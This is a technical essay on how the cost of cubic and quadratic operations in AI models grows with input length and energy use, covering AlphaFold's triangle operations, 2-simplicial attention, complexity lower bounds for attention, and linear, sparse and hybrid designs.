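The published running times show how much of this cubic growth reaches the whole program. On an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, one AlphaFold 2 model took 0.6 minutes for 256 residues, 1.1 minutes for 384 and 2.1 hours for 2,500. If time grew as a single power of length between two of these points, the exponent would be

p = ln(t₂/t₁) ÷ ln(L₂/L₁).

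From 384 to 2,500 residues, the length grows 6.5-fold and the time 115-fold, so the exponent p is ln 115 ÷ ln 6.5, or about 2.5. From 256 to 384 residues, p is only about 1.5, and it could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8 because these short times are rounded to a tenth of a minute. Jumper and colleagues also give running times for an older setting that repeated most of the work eight times. Rounding matters less for these longer times, which give exponents of 1.6 for the shorter range and 2.5 for the longer one.

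The exponent is lower for short proteins because much of the program's work does not involve a third residue. *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) gives equations for both triangle operations, from which their FLOPs can be counted. Let c be the number of features stored for each pair and L the number of residues. One block of the network contains two triangle attentions, two triangle multiplications and a small feed-forward network. For each pair, the block takes about 60c² FLOPs for steps that handle the pair alone and 12cL for steps that run over every third residue. The two are equal when L = 5c, which is 640 residues for AlphaFold's c of 128. Below that length, the quadratic part of the block takes more FLOPs than the cubic part.

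By this count, computation should grow 130-fold between 384 and 2,500 residues, close to the 115-fold growth in running time. Between 256 and 384 residues, computation should grow 2.6-fold, but running time grew only 1.8-fold. The count leaves out the network's computation on related protein sequences, which grows more slowly with length, and small inputs probably also left part of the chip idle.

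A V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory can handle proteins of up to about 1,300 residues. For the longest run, at 2,500 residues, Jumper and colleagues did the computation on one chip but used memory from others, which may have slowed the run and raised the exponent. They measured time, not energy. If the chip drew a steady 300 watts, the 384-residue run would use 5.5 Wh and the 2,500-residue run 630 Wh. But a chip draws less power while it waits for data, so energy may have grown more slowly than time. AlphaFold normally runs five models per protein and keeps the best result, which multiplies either figure by five. It also searches genetic databases on ordinary processors, and that search could be a noticeable part of the total for a short protein.

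### Cheaper triangles

Newer protein models keep the table of pairs and its cubic operations, so several groups have tried to make these operations more efficient. These groups all report time rather than energy.

*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Pairmixer, a design that keeps triangle multiplication but removes triangle attention altogether. Pairmixer replaces the main part of Boltz-1, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3. It reached the same average accuracy with 34% fewer GPU-days of training, though on one benchmark of protein complexes 63% of its predictions were acceptable, compared with 64% for Boltz-1. It cut the time per prediction from 34 to 21 seconds for an input of 512 tokens (residues, or atoms of smaller molecules) and from 1,000 to 250 seconds for 2,048 tokens.

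Pairmixer's computation still grows with the cube of the input length, and the reduction in FLOPs explains only part of this speed-up. At 2,048 tokens, removing triangle attention cuts the FLOPs in a block by a factor of about 2.4, but the whole program ran four times as fast. Triangle multiplication reduces to large matrix multiplications, which chips perform very efficiently, whereas triangle attention requires a separate attention calculation for each of the 2,048 rows and moves more data to and from memory.

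A better program for triangle attention can recover some of that loss without changing the model. In *TurboPairFormer*, Ran, Lowman and colleagues (2026) present one for Nvidia's H100 generation of chips. Training uses protein crops with a fixed number of tokens, and doubling the crop multiplies the computation in triangle attention by eight. But when the team trained OpenFold3, an open version of AlphaFold 3, on 16 H100s, doubling the crop from 384 to 768 tokens raised the computing time per step only from 5.26 to 12.58 seconds. At 768 tokens, each step took 1.73 times as long with OpenFold3's own program.

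The effective exponents of these programs vary widely, although every one of them contains cubic steps:

| Program | Length | Time | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, prediction | 256 to 384 | 0.6 to 1.1 minutes | 1.5 |
| AlphaFold 2, prediction | 384 to 2,500 | 1.1 minutes to 2.1 hours | 2.5 |
| Boltz-1, prediction | 512 to 2,048 | 34 to 1,000 seconds | 2.4 |
| Pairmixer, prediction | 512 to 2,048 | 21 to 250 seconds | 1.8 |
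| OpenFold3 with TurboPairFormer, training step | 384 to 768 | 5.26 to 12.58 seconds | 1.3 |

An effective exponent describes only the range over which it was measured. As inputs grow, the cubic steps take up more of the total and the exponent rises towards three, so extrapolating from Pairmixer's exponent of 1.8 to 20,000 tokens would give far too low an estimate.

### A subcubic design that sometimes runs a cubic program

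Moradzadeh and colleagues went further and lowered the exponent. Their operator, TriHyena, still updates each pair (i, j) by summing over every residue k, but the weight of each k depends only on the distance between j and k along the chain. Such a sum is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform can compute over a row of L entries in about L log L steps instead of L². With L rows, the total grows as L² log L instead of L³.

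At 2,048 residues, L³ is 186 times as large as L² log L, ignoring constants, but the measured gain was much smaller. Across seven types of Nvidia GPU and lengths of up to 2,048, a TriHyena layer trained 2.8 times as fast on average as an optimised triangle attention layer and twice as fast as triangle multiplication. The largest gain was sevenfold. For predictions, the average gain over triangle attention was only 1.5-fold, and on Nvidia's B300, TriHyena was about 12% slower than triangle multiplication. In training, its peak memory use was typically 21% higher than triangle attention's. These times are for single layers, so the gain for a whole model would be smaller still.

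The fast Fourier transform moves more data and makes little use of the matrix units that give AI chips most of their speed. On the B200 and B300, Moradzadeh and colleagues therefore added a second program that computes the convolution directly, in L² steps per row. Its total work grows as L³, the same exponent as the older design, but with a smaller constant factor. It can be faster than the Fourier method for proteins of up to 2,048 residues, a range that includes the lengths protein researchers normally use.

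TriHyena also computes something different from the operations it replaces, so developers have to train a model from scratch to use it. In a shortened training run of RosettaFold-3, replacing triangle attention with TriHyena left accuracy unchanged. Replacing triangle multiplication as well lowered the score for contacts between proteins from 0.290 to 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team trained on crops of 256 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 1,100, so some of that loss may come from the short crops.

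### Attention over three tokens at a time

Ordinary attention in a language model gives a score to each pair of tokens. 2-simplicial attention, named after the mathematical term for a triangle, gives one to each group of three. Every token has a query q, two different keys k and k′, and two values v and v′. The score for tokens i, j and l is

score(i, j, l) = Σₐ qᵢₐ · kⱼₐ · k′ₗₐ ÷ √d,

where the sum runs over the d numbers in each list. The layer turns the scores for token i into weights over all pairs (j, l), and uses them to average the products of vⱼ and v′ₗ. With n tokens, each query has up to n² pairs, so the work grows as n³. The appeal is that one layer can pick out relations among three tokens, such as three numbers that add up to zero, which ordinary attention finds much harder.

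Unrestricted 2-simplicial attention over a whole text would take too much computation for a language model. In Llama-3.1 8B, ordinary attention takes as much computation as the parameter work at 53,248 tokens. If every layer used unrestricted 2-simplicial attention instead, the two would be equal at about 231 tokens, the square root of that number.

*Fast and Simplex* (Roy, Chou et al., 2025) makes three-way attention usable by limiting each query to windows of 512 recent tokens for the first key and 32 for the second. Each query then has 16,384 pairs regardless of text length, so the total work grows linearly. By the paper's count, the windowed layer takes 6 × n × 512 × 32 FLOPs per unit of width and ordinary causal attention takes 2n², where n is the number of tokens. The two are equal at n = 3 × 16,384, or 49,152 tokens (48K). The windowed layer needs more computation than ordinary attention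 for shorter texts, six times as much at 8,192 tokens, and less for longer ones.

### Learning more per token

Roy and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same number of tokens, one an ordinary transformer and the other with 2-simplicial attention in every fourth layer. They compared the models' losses, a measure of prediction error, on four sets of mathematics, coding and knowledge questions. The 2-simplicial model was no better than the ordinary transformer with 1 billion active parameters, but its loss was 0.7–1.5% lower with 2 billion and 0.5–2.3% lower with 3.5 billion. They also conclude that loss falls with a steeper exponent as 2-simplicial models grow, but they fitted each exponent to only three model sizes.

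They wanted to get more from each token because they expect good training text to run short. This may not save energy, since each token may now take more computation. Their fit can be used to estimate roughly how much more would be acceptable. For an ordinary transformer, the loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, falls in proportion to N^−0.142, where N is the number of active parameters. An ordinary model would therefore need about 18% more parameters to match the 2.3% reduction in loss of the largest 2-simplicial model. On the other three sets, the figure ranges from 3% to 27%. If the new attention layers add more than that to the training computation, enlarging an ordinary model would achieve the same result with less computation.

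The extra computation could easily be of that size. If 8 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1 8B used the windowed operation in place of ordinary attention, the forward pass would take about 17% more FLOPs at 8,192 tokens, but no more than before at 49,152 tokens. Whether the design saves anything therefore depends on the length of the training sequences and the benchmark used. The main text of *Fast and Simplex* gives neither the total training computation nor the energy use of either design, so the question remains open. It reports a top speed of 520 trillion FLOP/s for the attention program, but describes the program as far from ready for production. The backward pass also recomputes some results to avoid slow memory operations, which adds work that the simple count leaves out.

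### The version with quadratic cost

Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, removed the windows and used another method to make computation grow as n² instead of n³. For a fixed query and second key, the three-way score is an ordinary dot product with the first key, so they could summarise all the first keys in a table of fixed size, as linear attention does. The layer still processes the second keys one by one. The result approximates full 2-simplicial attention.

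The constant is large, however. With the settings Das and colleagues used, each pair of tokens takes about 32,768 FLOPs per head, compared with 256 for ordinary attention with heads of the same size. The new layer therefore does about 128 times as much work, although both designs are O(n²). At 2,048 tokens, it also takes about five times as many FLOPs as the windowed version, and the gap widens with length because the windowed version's computation grows only linearly.

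Das and colleagues tested it in a small 24-layer model, where it replaced the six layers of ordinary attention. The other 18 layers used linear attention. After training on the same 15 billion tokens, the new model had a loss of 2.32, compared with 2.35 for the original, and did slightly better on three other measures of language prediction. They trained each model only once. At their training length of 2,048 tokens, the six new layers take about 1.2 billion FLOPs per token in the forward pass. If the model has the usual number of parameters for its width and depth, about 300 million, the rest of its computation takes about 0.6 billion. The new model would then need roughly three times as much computation per training token as the original. With the same total computation, the original model could have trained on about 45 billion tokens, but they did not run that comparison.

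## Whether attention has to cost quadratic time

FlashAttention speeds up standard attention, but the time it takes still grows quadratically with input length. Linear attention avoids quadratic growth by computing a different function. Nobody has found a practical way to compute standard attention in far fewer than n² steps for n tokens. In October 2026, two AI companies disproved the assumption behind theorists' explanation for this.

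### Hardness that depends on a hypothesis

Researchers are far from being able to prove outright, with current techniques, that a task like attention needs quadratic time. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that nobody has proved even that some problem in NP, a class that includes most practical search problems, needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input. Theorists therefore prove conditional lower bounds. They choose a problem for which decades of work have produced no fast algorithm, then show how to turn any fast algorithm for attention into a fast one for that problem.

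The underlying problem for attention is orthogonal vectors. Given N lists of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some pair of lists never has a one in the same position, as with (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1). Checking every pair takes about N² comparisons. According to the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, no algorithm does much better, even on short lists. More precisely, the hypothesis is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in N^(2−ε) steps when each list has c·log N entries.

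The main reason to believe this used to be the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false settings for v variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each with at most k variables. SETH states that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)v) steps. Ryan Williams connected the two hypotheses in 2005 with a short argument:

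1. Split the variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(v/2) possible settings.
2. For each setting, write a list with one entry per clause, which is zero if the setting already satisfies the clause and one if it doesn't.
3. A list from the first half and a list from the second are orthogonal exactly when their settings together satisfy every clause.

Each half of the v variables gives N = 2^(v/2) lists, so an algorithm that took N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95v) steps for every k, which would contradict the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH).

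### What the bounds for attention cover

Alman and Song applied this kind of reasoning to attention in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), as did Duman Keles and colleagues in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2023). Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues strengthened Alman and Song's result in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (September 2026). Both 2023 proofs use attention to find close pairs of vectors. One set of vectors supplies the queries and another the keys, arranged so that attention scores encode distances. The weighted averages of the values then reveal a close pair, so a single run of attention over n tokens replaces n² comparisons.

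The results hold under conditions on the head dimension h, which is the length of each query and key, and on B, the largest entry they may contain:

| Result | Head dimension | Largest entry | Accuracy that takes near-quadratic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duman Keles and colleagues | grows faster than log n | proportional to h^(3/2) | additive error that shrinks faster than any power of n |
| Alman and Song | proportional to log n | proportional to √(log n) | additive error of n^(−C), for some constant C |
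| Haverbeck and colleagues | proportional to log n | proportional to √(log n) | any additive error below 1/2 or relative error below 1 |

The limit on B also limits the scores, which can't exceed B² because these papers divide each one by h. To outweigh 100,000 other keys with scores of zero, a key needs a score of about ln 100,000, or 11.5, which requires entries of about 3.4. If the entries are much smaller, no small group of keys can dominate, and every output is a broad average. Alman and Song gave an algorithm for that case that runs in almost linear time, with an error that shrinks as any chosen power of 1/n.

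Their lower bound left a large gap, because the constant C could be huge. Haverbeck and colleagues note that it did not rule out a linear-time algorithm with an error of n^(−100), which no user could tell from an exact one. Haverbeck and colleagues close this gap by showing that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than a trivial program. With values between 0 and 1, a program that always outputs 1/2 has an additive error of at most 1/2, and one that always outputs 0 has a relative error of 1.

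Even an algorithm that first spends time organising the KV cache cannot guarantee a useful approximation for each new token in much less than linear time. It also cannot guarantee finding a small set of keys that receives a constant share of the attention that quickly, even when such a set exists.

### What the bounds rest on now

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that solving 3-SAT with v variables takes at least 2^(cv) steps for some constant c > 0. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic published a refutation of its own. For every fixed k, these algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT formula in 2^(O(v log log v / √(log v))) steps, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies ETH, so SETH is false too (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational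 Complexity blog, 2026). The stated assumption behind Haverbeck and colleagues' bound was therefore refuted about a month after they published it.

The bounds may still be true, because the proofs need only the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. SETH implies that hypothesis, but the hypothesis can be true even if SETH is false. Chukhin notes that nobody has derived a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors from the new SAT algorithms. The best known method takes N^(2−1/O(log c)) steps on vectors with c·log N entries, and its advantage over quadratic time shrinks as c grows.

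Alman and Song, like Haverbeck and colleagues, start from the hardness of finding an approximately closest pair, which Aviad Rubinstein derived from SETH in 2018. In *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (2019), Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed that a truly subquadratic algorithm for this problem would give one for orthogonal vectors, and vice versa, so the orthogonal vectors hypothesis is enough to support both results. In *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, Huang and Chen (2026) state a quadratic bound directly under that hypothesis. Their bound applies to any head dimension that grows with n, however slowly, though it allows much larger entries.

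The claim that attention needs quadratic time is therefore conditional. If the orthogonal vectors problem has no truly subquadratic algorithm for vectors of logarithmic length, then no truly subquadratic algorithm can usefully approximate attention in the worst case when the head dimension is proportional to log n and the entries are proportional to √(log n).

The hypothesis still appears to stand in early December 2026. Chukhin called it open in November, and *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026), from the same month, still assumes it. But it has lost much of its support. Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues argued in *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2018) that if it failed for longer lists, two other problems would have surprisingly fast algorithms. One of them was finding hypercliques, groups of points in a network whose links each join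 three or more points. Fischer has now given a faster algorithm for that problem in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), and the algorithm is almost entirely the work of AI models.

Two pieces of evidence still support the hypothesis, but both have gaps. Brunner and colleagues point out that SAT with clauses of unlimited length still has no fast algorithm. Williams's argument, however, turns such formulas into lists with one entry per clause, which can be far longer than log N, and the attention bounds need short lists. Chukhin proved without any hypothesis that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly N² gates to solve orthogonal vectors on lists of polylogarithmic length. But such circuits are too weak to compute efficiently whether a list has an odd number of ones. Fischer also notes that the recent refutations all came from algebraic algorithms,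 which add, subtract and multiply, and we can infer little about those from the circuit bound. Several hypotheses of similar standing were refuted within a few weeks, so it would be unwise to treat this one as permanent.

### Why a lower exponent may save nothing

Even if the hypothesis were disproved, the electricity used by AI might hardly change. The 3SUM problem, which asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, illustrates why. For decades nobody could improve on the exponent of 2 taught in algorithms classes. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's Claude, that takes O(n^1.9992) steps. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is 1.1% less than n², ignoring constant factors. For the number of steps to halve, n would have to be 2^1250, a number with 377 digits. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without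 Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that others improved on the result within days, but such a theoretical breakthrough can leave every practical program unchanged.

The subroutine behind the 3SUM result resembles attention in that it computes selected entries of the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, and the table of attention scores is a product of that shape. Alman and Vassilevska Williams guarantee a running time of N²/D^0.063 when the thin side D is at most N^(1/18). With a head size of 128, the guarantee would apply only to inputs of at least 128^18 tokens, or about 10^38, and N² would be divided by only 1.36.

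Attention can be computed in subquadratic time when the head dimension is fixed, as it is in any finished model. Huang and Chen give an algorithm that takes about n^(2−2/(⌊h/2⌋+1)) steps in expectation for n tokens, where ⌊h/2⌋ is half the head dimension, rounded down. This is almost linear for two or three dimensions, n^1.5 for six or seven, and about n^1.97 for the usual 128. At 100,000 tokens, the lower exponent alone would save 30% of the steps compared with n^2. But the formula omits factors that depend on the head dimension, and these probably outweigh the saving many times over.

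The lower bounds have three similar limits, and designers have exploited all of them. The bounds concern algorithms that must be accurate on every possible input, including ones built to be difficult, while a language model processes ordinary text and code. They also don't rule out reducing the work by a large constant factor, since a program that did a hundredth of the usual work would still take quadratic time. Finally, they apply only to standard attention, so a model can avoid them by learning to do its job with a different computation.

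### Attending to fewer tokens

The simplest method is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the w most recent tokens. Attention in a layer of width d takes about 4nwd FLOPs instead of 2n²d, and the layer's KV cache stops growing at w entries. A 4,096-token window cuts the attention computation for a 100,000-token input to about a twelfth.

A token outside the window can still have an indirect effect, because each layer passes on a mixture of what its window contained. In a stack of 32 such layers, information can travel up to 32 × 4,096 tokens, or about 131,000. But each layer averages it with other information, so a sliding window is poorly suited to retrieving an exact number from the first page of a long report.

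Learned sparse attention lets the model choose which distant tokens matter. A small scoring network, often called an indexer, rates every earlier token for each query, and the layer then runs ordinary attention on the k tokens with the highest ratings. If the indexer's own queries have r numbers in total, a layer takes about

n²r + 4nkd FLOPs.

The first term is still quadratic. The design saves work because r is much smaller than d, but it can never cut attention FLOPs by more than a factor of 2d/r. For a layer as wide as Llama-3.1 8B's (d = 4,096), with r = 256 and k = 2,048, it would need about 14 times fewer attention FLOPs than standard attention at 100,000 tokens. The factor would stay below 32 at any input length.

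During decoding, the layer reads only the k chosen cache entries and the indexer's short keys. But any token may be chosen later, so the server has to keep the whole cache in memory. Sparse selection therefore reduces memory traffic much more than the memory each user takes up.

Haverbeck and colleagues' result on retrieving important keys applies to this design too, so no fast method can guarantee finding the right keys for every input. An indexer works to the extent that real text is predictable, and only tests on real tasks can show how often it misses important keys.

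### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention, as an earlier section explained, adds the product of each token's key and value, kᵀv, to a table S of h × h numbers per head. The newer designs that Park and colleagues describe differ in how they update it:

- Mamba-2, a state-space model, first multiplies the table by a number α between 0 and 1, which depends on the current token. Old content fades, so S becomes αS + kᵀv, with a factor that also adjusts the strength of each new entry.
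- DeltaNet looks up what the table already returns for the new key and adds only the difference, so S becomes S + βkᵀ(v − kS), where β sets how strongly the layer writes. This is the delta rule.
- Gated DeltaNet combines fading with the delta rule.
- Kimi Delta Attention also combines them, but lets each of the h key channels fade at its own rate.

The simple table takes 4h² FLOPs per token and head. The delta rule's extra lookup adds 2h² and fading adds about h², so Gated DeltaNet, which uses both, takes about 7h². Gated DeltaProduct makes several delta-rule updates per token and takes proportionally more.

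The fixed memory is small. In a layer shaped like those of Llama-3.1 8B, it consists of 32 tables of 128 × 128 numbers, which take up as much space as the KV cache of 256 tokens. If the program stores the tables in 32-bit numbers, as Park and colleagues' programs do, they take up as much space as the cache of 512 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, a standard layer reads about 200 to 400 times as much data for each new token as a layer with fixed memory does.

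### What the fixed memory forgets

A KV cache keeps every key separately, so a query can pick out one token among 100,000. A fixed-size table has to store them all in the same entries. In the simplest failure, described by Park and colleagues, two tokens have the same key but different values. Plain linear attention then returns the sum of the values, and neither can be recovered. The delta rule solves this by replacing the old value with the new one.

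The table still has limited capacity. A query retrieves the value stored under its own key, plus a share of every other value in proportion to how much the keys overlap. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can be mutually perpendicular, so a 129th must overlap with at least one of them. If the keys were random, the interference in a table without fading or the delta rule would be about as strong as the wanted value after 128 tokens and 28 times as strong after 100,000. Fading and the delta rule reduce the interference by discarding or overwriting old content, which helps only if the model can predict what it won't need. A phone number in the middle of a long document may look unimportant until the user asks for it.

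Log-linear attention is a compromise that keeps a separate table for each of several stretches of text, with short stretches for recent tokens and longer ones for earlier tokens. The number of tables grows with the logarithm of the text's length n, so 100,000 tokens need at most 17 tables, and total computation grows as n log n. In the Llama-sized example, 17 tables use as much memory as the cache for about 4,350 tokens.

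Amin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention*, tested small versions of this design on recall. Each 128-token sequence contained up to 32 key-value pairs, and the model had to give the value for each key. With 32 pairs, the original design averaged 2.9% accuracy in one set of five training runs and 60.9% in another. Its best run reached 99.3%, so the memory was evidently large enough, but in most runs the model failed to learn how to use it. A version that set each table's weight according to the current token averaged 57.9% and 99.6% in the same two sets. Poor recall in a linear design can therefore come from unstable training as well as from lack of space. However, a test with 32 pairs provides little evidence about recall from documents with thousands of facts.

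### What open-weight models use

Many laboratories have settled on hybrids. If F of the L layers keep standard attention and the rest use a fixed-size memory, a forward pass takes about

2Nn + 2n²dF + 4ndh(L − F) FLOPs,

plus the extra work of the newer update rules. With 8 standard layers out of 32, Llama-3.1 8B would need about half its usual FLOPs at 100,000 tokens, whereas replacing attention in every layer would save 65%. The KV cache would shrink from 13 to 3.3 gigabytes, so a server could fit about four times as many users' caches into the same memory.

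Park and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron 3, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.8, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 as hybrids. The reports of DeepSeek and MiniMax, two other Chinese laboratories, describe different choices:

| Model | How it handles long inputs |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 | Mamba-2 in most sequence layers, standard attention in a few |
| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.8 | Gated DeltaNet with some standard attention |
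| Kimi Linear, Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention with some full attention |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | an indexer that selects 2,048 tokens for each query |
| MiniMax-01 and M1 (2025) | linear attention in seven of every eight layers |
| MiniMax-M2 (2025) | standard attention in every layer |

Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear both have three linear layers for each layer of full attention. Moonshot reported that this ratio cut Kimi Linear's cache by up to 75% and let it generate text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. DeepSeek's indexer uses low-precision arithmetic to reduce the compute it needs, but DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that the indexer's work still grows quadratically. Every model in the table therefore contains a quadratic step, and the designs differ mainly in that step's constant factor.

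MiniMax's return to standard attention is the most informative case, because the company had already trained and released large hybrids. When it released M2 in October 2025, its engineers said that hybrids had matched full attention on common benchmarks, but that larger models showed clear weaknesses in complex multi-step reasoning. They also found the supporting software immature. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision storage and did not yet work well with prefix caching or speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

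The lack of prefix caching can cancel the benefit of a lower exponent. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens in each of 50 turns, Llama-3.1 8B needs 4.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs with standard attention and a working cache. A fully linear version that had to reprocess the conversation at every turn would need 3.6 × 10¹⁶, about nine times as many, nearly all of it parameter work. Software can fix this by saving the memory table at the end of each turn, which takes little storage because the table is small. But a saved table is useful only if the next prompt continues from exactly that point, because the program can't remove later tokens from the table as it can from a KV cache.

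## Comparing a costly design with a cheaper one

A hybrid needs fewer operations than a standard transformer on a long input, but it may still use more energy to do the same job, either because its software is slower or because it needs more parameters to give equally good answers. A comparison may miss this, depending on what the researchers hold equal, which input lengths and batch sizes they test, and how well they tune the software for each design.

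### What to hold equal

The same models can rank differently on parameter count, FLOPs and speed, as Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues argued in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021). A paper that reports only one of these measures can therefore make a design look more efficient than it is.

Parameter counts mislead because models use their parameters a different number of times. A Universal Transformer runs the same layer repeatedly, so it has few parameters but needs as much computation as a model whose layers all differ. Mixture-of-experts models have many parameters and use few of them for each token. Input length changes the computation while leaving the parameters almost untouched. Dehghani and colleagues show this with the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token:

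| Patch width (pixels) | Tokens | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Time per picture (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.5 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.6 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

These counts treat a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. The version with the fewest parameters needs 84 times as many operations as the version with the most. Going from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches quadruples the tokens but multiplies the operations by 4.5 and the time by 5.5.

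FLOP counts leave out memory traffic and how much of the work a chip can do at once. In another test, a Vision Transformer with 48 layers looked clearly better than a wider, shallower one with similar FLOPs and parameters. Its advantage largely disappeared when the team compared speed, because a chip has to run layers one after another. Speed and energy use reflect these effects, but they also depend on the chip and the programmer's skill.

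Every way of matching two designs can make the comparison unfair. Matching FLOPs can severely weaken the baseline. Matching the FLOPs of Perceiver IO, a design that compresses long inputs, meant shrinking the BERT baseline to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Matching training tokens ignores how much computation each token takes. The linearised 2-simplicial model in an earlier section did slightly better than its baseline on the same text, but probably needed three times the computation. Comparisons by training time are easy to game, because lowering the learning rate early gives good results sooner but a worse final model.

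The most sensible way to estimate the energy difference between two designs is to compare them at equal quality. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for judging language models by joules per token, counts a saving only if scores on a general test and a long-context test stay within stated tolerances of the reference model's and responses stay fast enough. Matching quality in practice means testing several sizes of each design, plotting quality against energy, and reading off the energy at the same quality. With only one model of each design, the comparison works only if their scores happen to be close.

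### Software, input length and batch size

If the software for one design is poor, the input length at which two designs run equally fast can have little to do with how quickly that design's computation grows. In *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers*, Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama-style transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, on A100 hardware. Each model had about 50 million parameters. They concluded that the transformer becomes slower than Mamba beyond about 370 tokens.

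At that length, attention makes up only 7–13% of the FLOPs in this transformer's layers, depending on whether the program skips masked pairs. The transformer also used memory that grew with the square of the input length, and it ran out at 8,192 tokens. The program was probably storing whole tables of attention scores, which FlashAttention avoids doing.

The figure of 370 also leaves out the fixed part of each cost, which a crossover length should include. Koledoye and colleagues fitted the running times, in milliseconds, as 4.3 × 10⁻⁵·n² + 5.2 for the transformer and 0.016·n + 0.8 for Mamba. The terms that depend on n are equal at about 370 tokens, but when the fixed terms are included, Mamba is faster at every length in these equations. In the measurements, it was already twice as fast at 512 tokens.

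Poorly optimized software can also put the design that needs less computation at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues point out that vLLM runs recurrent layers as a series of separate small programs, so their measurements understate what those layers could achieve with better code. Comparisons should use the best available software for each design and name it. *The Framework Tax* (2023) notes that FLOPs often fail to predict real efficiency, so counting them can't replace measuring each design this way.

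The input lengths should cover the range that users send and include lengths on both sides of the expected crossover. Researchers should also test quality at those lengths, because a model can answer short questions well and still miss facts in a long document.

Batch size can matter more than the choice of design. Ma and colleagues got a more than twentyfold saving from a batch of 32, far larger than any difference they found between designs. A comparison should therefore test both designs at the same batch size. It should also test each at the largest batch it can fit into memory, because a design with a smaller cache can serve more users at once, and a test at equal batch sizes doesn't measure that advantage.

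### A transformer, a hybrid and Mamba-2 on a consumer GPU

Mitra, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context*, compared small models on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with one request at a time. Below 16,000 tokens, the transformer used the least energy. At 57,000 tokens it used about four times as much as Mamba-2:

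| Design | Smaller model | Energy at 57,000 tokens (joules) | Larger model | Time to first token at 57,000 tokens (seconds) | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,492 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.24 | 47.1% |
| Hybrid | Falcon-H1-0.5B | 613 | Falcon-H1-1.5B | 2.95 | 49.4% |
| State-space | Mamba2-780m | 370 | Mamba2-1.3B | 1.35 | 36.1% |

On MMLU, a broad four-choice test of knowledge, the larger Mamba-2 model scored 36.3% and the larger Qwen model 61.1%. Guessing would score 25%. Mamba-2 therefore saved energy but with a large loss of quality. The hybrid also saved energy, and it scored slightly higher than the transformer on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

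The energy figures come from the smaller models and the accuracy figures from the larger ones, so the study doesn't give both for any one model. The small Mamba-2 model has about 50% more parameters than the small Qwen model, which puts it at a disadvantage on short prompts. Training data probably explain much of the difference in accuracy, since Qwen2.5 was trained on about 18 trillion tokens and the Mamba-2 models on about 300 billion.

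Mitra and colleagues also used basic software, plain PyTorch, so that they could study each operation separately. When they ran the small Qwen model in vLLM, its time to process 32,000 tokens fell from 1,250 to 719 milliseconds. If vLLM cut energy at 57,000 tokens by the same proportion, the transformer would use about 860 joules, still 2.3 times as much as Mamba-2 and 1.4 times as much as the hybrid. Better software might also reduce the energy the other two models use.

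### Recurrent hybrids and a compressed cache on an H200

Ma and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running models of about four billion parameters in vLLM on a data-centre chip. The model they call "Mamba2" is Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which has 21 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers. Their "GDN" model, Qwen3.5-4B, has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. Both are hybrids whose attention layers still add a quadratic term, so the results don't show how much energy a pure state-space model would use.

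When processing 32 prompts at a time, the two hybrids used 19–28% less prefill energy than the attention-based models at 16,000 tokens and 35–44% less at 32,000. The saving grows with length, as expected when a design removes most of the quadratic work. The saving appeared only after the team turned off prefix caching.

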